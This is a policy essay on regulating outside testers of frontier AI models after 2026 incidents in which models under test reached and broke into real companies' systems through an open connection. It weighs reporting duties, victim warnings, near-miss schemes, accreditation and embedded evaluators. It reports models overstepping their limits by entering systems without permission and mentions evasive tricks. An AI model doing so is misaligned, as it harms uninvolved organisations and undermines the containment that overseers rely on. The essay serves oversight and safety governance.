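The simplest remedy would be to require any organisation that tests a frontier model for a lab to report when the model enters a system without permission. The trigger would have to be the unauthorised access itself, because a threshold of deaths or billions of dollars in damage would exclude every case known so far. California's incident reports need only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A tester could supply these within 72 hours, even if it were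 still investigating.

Such a duty would let a vendor report despite its contract. The regulator would also receive both the lab's and the vendor's accounts of the same accident, and could ask about any differences. An official with both accounts of the July incidents could have asked why Anthropic described three scenarios while Irregular's summary described only one.

The regulator would still need to publish something for the public to benefit. After allowing time for repairs, it could release the number of outside organisations each tester had reached, without naming the clients. If a tester had only one client, the regulator might have to combine its figure with those of other testers.

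A single state couldn't easily impose mandatory reporting on a foreign vendor, but it could attach the duty to tests of models whose developers it already regulates and make those developers include it in their vendor contracts. Huxiu describes an Illinois law whose triggers include development, which suggests that legislators are willing to regulate models before release. According to the article, however, the main disclosure duties in such laws still begin at deployment.

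### Telling clients and the organisations affected

A separate duty would require whoever discovers a break-in to tell all affected clients and third parties within a few days. The requirement to tell clients would have made little difference in July, when Irregular told its other clients within days of hearing from Anthropic. It would matter more for a vendor that wanted to hide a fault from its clients.

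The second half would have mattered more. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a report to the state, but they don't require anyone to warn the company whose systems a model has hacked. Under the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a lab's report must identify the victim, but the report goes to the AI Office. Officials could therefore learn of a break-in before the victim does.

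Informed victims would also make silence riskier for a vendor, since most of them have no contract with it. In the worked example, a vendor with one affected client kept quiet, but adding a second, independent client was just enough to make it disclose. A victim the vendor was legally required to warn would have the same effect, if that victim was as likely to speak as the second client.

The effect would be smaller if victims kept quiet to protect their reputations or because a lab paid them. Legislators could bar labs and vendors from requiring silence in exchange for help with repairs. Identifying a victim may take time, as it did for one of the three victims in Anthropic's case, and a small business might reasonably mistake the warning for a scam. The deadline for warning victims would therefore have to allow for honest attempts that fail.

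### Confidential reports of near misses

Aviation has a long-running scheme for reporting mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a similar crash on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

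The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then set up a reporting programme, but people were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes identifying details from each report before sharing its lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

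A near miss in AI testing might be an open connection that no model had used, or a model's failed attempt to reach a real company. The EU's Code defines near misses similarly but includes them only as supporting data, drawn from monitoring after release, in a report on a serious incident. A tester that finds an open connection and closes it before a model uses it has nothing to report under the Code.

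An ASRS-style scheme wouldn't have excused Irregular's break-ins, which were accidents rather than near misses. The scheme might have helped if someone had noticed the open connection before a model used it. Other testers could then have checked their own networks, as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The main difficulty is keeping the source of a report anonymous. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report of a fault that affected several labs' hacking tests would point to a handful of companies. The body running the scheme could publish only the general lesson, or wait until it had several similar reports, though waiting would defeat some of the scheme's purpose.

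Immunity also has little value for a tester that faces no penalty. A near-miss scheme would work better alongside a direct duty, because testers would then gain from reporting early. The immunity should cover only regulatory fines. An organisation that lost data in a test could still sue, and a vendor that knowingly kept using an open connection would get no protection.

### Reports that could help attackers

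A detailed report of how a model got into a company's systems would be useful to criminals, and so would a government database of such reports. This is a good reason to delay publishing the technical details, but a weaker reason not to file a report, since the regulator initially needs only dates, the number of organisations affected and a general cause.

Affected organisations need the details to repair their systems. Withholding those details can also help attackers, who can use the same weaknesses until the owners fix them.

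Near-miss reports carry less risk because the fault is usually in the tester's own network, and the tester can fix it before reporting. A report that describes a model's evasive trick could still teach someone else to use it, so the scheme would need to restrict access to such reports.

### Whether a duty to report would discourage looking

If vendors must report only the breaches they know about, they have more reason not to look for them. In the worked example, disclosure costs a vendor 10. Suppose a vendor that didn't know about its breach would lose 15 if someone else revealed it, half as much as a vendor that had hidden it. With a 0.2 chance of exposure, not knowing costs 3 on average, so a vendor that cared only about money wouldn't look for breaches.

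This is a serious objection to a direct duty, and it applies equally to a duty to warn victims. The best reply is to require testers to look for incidents as well as report them. A tester would have to check every path to the internet before a test, keep its logs where nobody could alter them, and search them afterwards. A regulator could then penalise a missing log without proving that a model had escaped. The Code applies similar reasoning to labs. It warns that evidence "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a lab learns of an incident, and commits labs to tracking relevant information beforehand.

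The search needn't be very expensive. Anthropic found its first three incidents in two days, though it has far more staff and computing power than a start-up. Since labs also hold transcripts, a vendor that avoided looking would risk a client finding a breach first, as happened to Irregular.

A near-miss scheme gives vendors more reason to look for faults, because a vendor that found one early could report it with little harm to itself. But a vendor that expects to find nothing still saves money by not searching, so a duty to keep logs and check them would probably still be needed alongside immunity. Euronews reported that the Commission's independent scientific advisers were already concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

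### The burden on small testers

Irregular and Apollo Research are both small, so a rule that required a large legal department would favour bigger competitors. Penalties could also hurt small testers more. A $1 million fine is trivial for Anthropic but could be a substantial part of a company like Irregular's yearly revenue.

Exempting small firms, as the Code allows for some of its reporting commitments, would defeat the purpose of mandatory reporting. The EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and modest revenue. By headcount, that would exempt Irregular, METR and Apollo Research, and therefore most testing of frontier models.

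Legislators could instead keep the first report short, scale fines to revenue and let the lab pay for the longer investigation. From 2027, New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering the RAISE Act, and it could fund a reporting office for testers in the same way. Near-miss reports would be voluntary and warnings to victims would be rare, so neither should cost a careful vendor much. Checking networks and storing logs for every test would cost more, and vendors would presumably pass some of that cost on to labs. A vendor that already does this work might welcome the rule, since its rivals could no longer undercut it by skipping the checks.

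## Whether accreditation or a different payer would change the incentive

A reporting law mostly deals with a tester after something has gone wrong. An accreditor could inspect the tester's network and logs before a lab hired it, and could withdraw accreditation if the tester hid a failure. Other reforms would change who hires or pays the tester without changing its methods.

### How accreditation works

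A laboratory that tests drinking water usually follows a published standard, which covers how it runs tests, trains staff and keeps records. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, sends assessors to read the laboratory's procedures, watch its staff at work and check a sample of past jobs. If they are satisfied, the body accredits the laboratory for specified tests and sends assessors back every year or two.

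Accredited laboratories also take proficiency tests. An organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and scores each answer as

z = (x − X) ÷ σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory and a score beyond 3 in either direction is a failure. If the accepted value is 50 and σ is 4, a laboratory that reports 56 scores 1.5 and passes, while one that reports 64 scores 3.5 and fails.

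A testing laboratory that keeps failing, or doesn't fix a serious fault, can lose its accreditation until it fixes the problem. Suspension hurts only if customers or the law require accreditation. If all four AI labs required it, an accreditor could do to an AI evaluation vendor roughly what Mozilla did to DigiNotar, and the accreditor would have no model of its own to defend.

An organiser could check AI vendors' accuracy by giving several of them the same model and comparing their scores. Checking containment would be cheaper, because it doesn't need a dangerous model. Each vendor could run a small program that tries every route to an outside server belonging to the organiser. A vendor would pass if nothing reached the server and the vendor's own monitors reported the attempts. Irregular would have failed this test whenever its machines' connection was open.

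### What ISO/IEC 17025 would miss

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard whose confidentiality clause would cover a vendor's own logs, is mostly meant to help prevent wrong results. An assessor would ask whether an AI vendor's staff were competent, whether its hacking challenges measured what the vendor said they did, and how uncertain its scores were.

The standard also requires a laboratory whose work departs from its own procedures to judge how serious the problem is, stop work and tell the customer if necessary, and correct the cause. Irregular did much the same in July when it paused the affected tests, told its clients and closed the connection. If Irregular had been accredited, it could have published the same August post and still complied with the standard.

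The rules on premises are meant to stop heat, dust and other surrounding conditions from spoiling the results. They aren't designed to protect the surroundings from the sample, because a sample such as a piece of steel can't leave the lab on its own. An assessor might still have noticed the open connection, since Irregular's tests were supposed to run offline. But a yearly visit on a random date had only about an even chance of falling within the roughly six months that the fault existed, and the assessor would also have had to pick an affected environment to check.

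An accreditor could add its own containment rules, such as a network check before every run and logs that staff can't alter. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) find that traditional IT and security audit skills transfer well to checking access controls, logging and monitoring. They also expect these checks to go out of date more slowly than tests of a model's behaviour. The same should be true of a vendor's network, so a containment inspector wouldn't need to be an expert on frontier models.

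### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for auditing labs. They want independent auditors to verify labs' safety and security claims, and they sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence the auditor's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor does | Who audits | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
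| AAL-1 | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on what the lab says | One organisation, which discloses conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Spends months on several systems and the lab's practices, with samples of logs and staff interviews | Accredited organisations with varied income and published terms | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Monitors the lab for years and can examine anything | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the lab | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
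| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, assuming that the lab may be trying to deceive | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The levels rate what an auditor knows about a lab and don't cover how safely the auditor runs its own tests, so even an AAL-3 audit could use a machine with an open internet connection. An audit of the lab at AAL-2 or above might still have uncovered Irregular's fault, because the auditor would sample testing logs, and Anthropic's transcripts had contained evidence of the break-ins for months.

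Brundage and colleagues also propose independence rules. An auditor's payment shouldn't depend on its findings, lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the lab, and audit firms should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. A firm also shouldn't depend too much on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of yearly fees. If four labs paid a vendor equally, they could supply at most 60% of its income under a 15% limit, or 40% under a 10% limit. The vendor would have to earn the rest elsewhere, which might also make it more careful, since outside income makes reputation effective in the model by Mathis and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has so few companies that the limit may have to be higher.

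The paper proposes overseeing auditors through an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors". The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The new body could repeat an audit with the same access, fine the auditor or withdraw its accreditation. This part of the plan comes closest to dealing with a tester's own failures, but it is designed to catch poor audits, so it would need additional rules on containment and on warning affected third parties.

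### Licensing by governments

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI models. The state could withdraw the licence from any that did the job badly. An early version would have given developers that passed some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give labs a reason to submit to assessment, but also to look for the most lenient licensed body. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53, its reporting law, will matter around the world, and a licensing scheme could have a similar influence.

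The British government's September 2025 plans for third-party AI assurance start with individual practitioners instead of firms. The first steps are a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later become a basis for certifying practitioners. A professional code might help an engineer object when an employer wants to keep a failure quiet, though a certified engineer can still leave a connection open.

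Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards government licensing during 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said each frontier developer should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles, three about outside scrutiny and two about the pace of AI development.

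*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes an outline under which government agencies, or third parties they license, would have to test frontier models for risks that include cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release or its use inside the lab. Labs would also have to disclose serious incidents and give "embedded" evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. A licensing agency could make containment a condition of the licence, which no accreditor can do today. But the outline, as Stanton reports it, does not specify who would choose and pay each lab's tester.

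### Evaluators inside the lab

Anthropic has begun trying embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) adds that there are limited exceptions for sensitive information. These terms are better than the ones METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

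Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument also fits the Irregular case, in which several of the models were early versions or internal research models.

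Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Amodei's proposed legislation would address the objection about authority, but it wouldn't remove the social ties between people who trained and worked together.

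### What the industry has written so far

Private standards are more developed on independence than on containment. The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025, has published a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose who they are, what they tested, what limits the lab placed on access and publication, and any conflicts of interest. It also bars payment that depends on the result. None of these provisions concerns keeping a model inside its test environment. The forum's founding members included METR but not Irregular.

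The white paper on good practice that Irregular promised in August could fill that gap, though it isn't clear whether it has come out. Irregular has just had a serious failure and knows a lot about how containment goes wrong, so the paper could be useful even though the company has an interest in setting a standard it can easily meet. But a standard is only the first part of accreditation. Nobody would inspect vendors against the white paper, and they could ignore it without penalty.

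Most of the public institutions are also missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a policy proposal that OpenAI published in June. It finds that the proposal gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the assessor institutions the scheme depends on. Policymakers would have to do much of the work of building those institutions.

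### Setting the standard, choosing the tester and paying

Discussions of independence often treat three decisions as one: who sets the standard a tester must meet, who chooses the tester for a given model, and who pays. Under the client-pays arrangement, the lab chooses and pays the tester and, because there is no binding standard, also has a lot of influence over which standard the tester must meet.

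Changing who pays for evaluations would not remove every conflict of interest, as Accenture's work for Anthropic shows. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm would evaluate Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic is paying, and it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. But Accenture also earns money by helping companies use Claude. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its models. Even if a public fund paid for the evaluations, Accenture would still have a business that depends partly on Claude's reputation. A company of its size would easily satisfy a 15% limit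 on income from one client, so the rule separating auditing from consulting would matter more.

METR is the reverse case. It took no payment for investigating OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI still decided which dates it could examine.

**Central assignment** would take the choice of vendor away from labs. In the earlier worked example, fear of losing the next contract silenced a vendor with four affected clients. That fear would mostly disappear if a public body allocated the work and didn't hold honest disclosures against the vendor. The body could also write a right to disclose evaluator failures into the contracts, and limit how many labs relied on one vendor, which the labs didn't manage to do themselves. But central assignment needs several vendors able to do the same work, and the body would have to know which vendor suits which model.

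**Pooled fees** would change only the payer. A lab that no longer paid its tester directly could still refuse to work with one that disclosed failures. A pool works better when the body that runs it also assigns the testers, as in the Gujarat reform, which added random re-checks. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy, and businesses that use the models. They favour further research over choosing one now, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

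Money probably isn't the main obstacle. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's investment alone would average at least $200 million a year, which would pay for roughly 200 audits at the minimum AAL-2 price.

**Government testing** removes the fee and the sales motive. AISI's failure shows that government testers can still be careless, although the institute published within a week. Few governments could do this on a large scale. Brundage and colleagues note that AISI's American counterpart has substantially fewer resources.

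**Required rotation** would make a lab change testers every few years, so no vendor could count on keeping a client by being discreet. Gujarat's old rules required rotation, and auditors still filed false readings. A new accounting auditor may discover what the old one missed, but a new AI vendor would normally bring its own test environments and never see its predecessor's logs. Rotation also conflicts with AAL-3, which relies on auditors getting to know a lab over several years, and it would make new models' scores harder to compare with those of older models.

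### What each reform would have done in 2026

The table applies each proposal to Irregular's open connection and the silence that followed.

| Reform | Prevented the fault? | Found it sooner? | Made the vendor speak sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 as written | Unlikely | Perhaps, at a yearly visit | To clients only, which Irregular did anyway |
| Accreditation with containment checks | Probably | Yes | Only if the rules required it |
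| AAL audits of labs | No | Perhaps, from AAL-2 | Perhaps, for fear the auditor would speak first |
| Licensed verifiers, as in SB 813 | Only if the licence covered containment | Same | Depends on the licence |
| British plans for certifying practitioners | Unlikely | Unlikely | A little, through a code of ethics |
| Amodei's outline | Only if the licence covered containment | Probably, if embedded evaluators read the transcripts | Perhaps, since labs would have to disclose serious incidents |
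| Irregular's white paper | If vendors followed it | If vendors followed it | Unlikely |
| Central assignment | No | No | Probably, if the contract allowed it |
| Pooled fees | Slightly | Slightly | Not alone |
| Government testing | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| Required rotation | No | Unlikely | Slightly |

Only a direct check on containment would have had a good chance of preventing the break-ins. Changing the payer would have helped mainly by funding more careful work, but Irregular seems to have lacked time at least as much as money. Lahav blamed time pressure for the missing isolation controls, and that pressure probably came from labs' release schedules. A pool could pay a vendor twice as much and still give it only three days to do the work. An accreditor could address this by requiring someone other than the engineer who built a test to check the network before the test starts.

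Embedded evaluators might have made the most difference at Google. An evaluator there would presumably have heard about the break-ins at the end of July, when Google did. If it had the same right to publish as METR has at Anthropic, it could have told the public weeks before 18 September. Irregular would then have had less reason to protect Google's silence, and more reason to expect someone to correct a misleading post.

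Accreditation could make a vendor either more open or more secretive, depending on what the accreditor punishes. In the worked example, a vendor loses 10 if it discloses a failure and 30 if it is caught hiding one, so it discloses when the chance of exposure is above one third. Suppose a suspended vendor loses another 30. If the accreditor suspends vendors only for hiding a failure, a vendor caught doing so loses 60, and the threshold falls to one sixth. A vendor with one affected client, which had a 0.2 chance of exposure, would now disclose.

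If the accreditor suspends vendors for the failure itself, a vendor loses 40 by disclosing and 60 by being caught. The chance of exposure above which disclosure is the better choice rises to two thirds, so even a vendor with four independent clients, whose chance of exposure was 0.59, would stay silent. An accreditor that wants to hear about failures therefore has to treat the ones vendors report much more gently than the ones it discovers. But a vendor that keeps repeating the same mistake should still lose its accreditation, however promptly it reports it.

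Random inspections would also help. If inspectors examined one test in five, as the re-checkers in Gujarat did with readings, and always found and publicised a hidden breach, the single-client vendor's chance of exposure would rise from 0.2 to 0.36, just enough to make disclosure cheaper than concealment.

### Too few testers, and friendly accreditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI. A demanding standard could disqualify many of them. It might also reduce testing, because the EU's Code of Practice excuses labs from using independent outside evaluators if they can't find qualified ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting people without accreditation do limited technical work under an accredited lead. A containment standard would put less strain on the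 supply of evaluators than a standard for judging dangerous abilities, since ordinary network auditors could check compliance with it.

The same shortage makes it easier for the industry to capture the accreditor. Inspectors who understand frontier testing would mostly come from vendors and labs, and many would expect to return. Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders significant representation on the oversight body's board, fund the body from several sources and let more than one government appoint members. These are sensible precautions, but the standards may need as much protection as the board. Anthropic's June framework has governments and industry setting the standards for evaluators together. Labs have good reason to want strict containment rules, which protect them from embarrassment, but less reason to want testers to have a strong right to publish.

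Entry barriers are a more serious concern in a market where all four labs already used the same cybersecurity vendor. Irregular has raised $80 million and could afford to prepare for an inspection, but a new firm with five engineers might not. If the new firm gave up, accreditation would strengthen the vendor whose failure prompted it. An accreditor could reduce this risk by basing its fees on revenue and by approving small firms for one type of test at a time. It could also offer them a shared network that has already been inspected, although a fault in that network would affect every firm using it.

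Labs might also stop cooperating. Outside testing is still largely voluntary in the United States, and a lab that disliked its assigned tester or the publication rules could do more of the testing itself. Labs that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge lets each lab choose which ones. Amodei argued in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defector could put the public at risk. Central assignment probably requires a law for the same reason, since the labs with the most to hide would be the first to leave a voluntary scheme, and vendors willing to keep quiet for them would still have clients.
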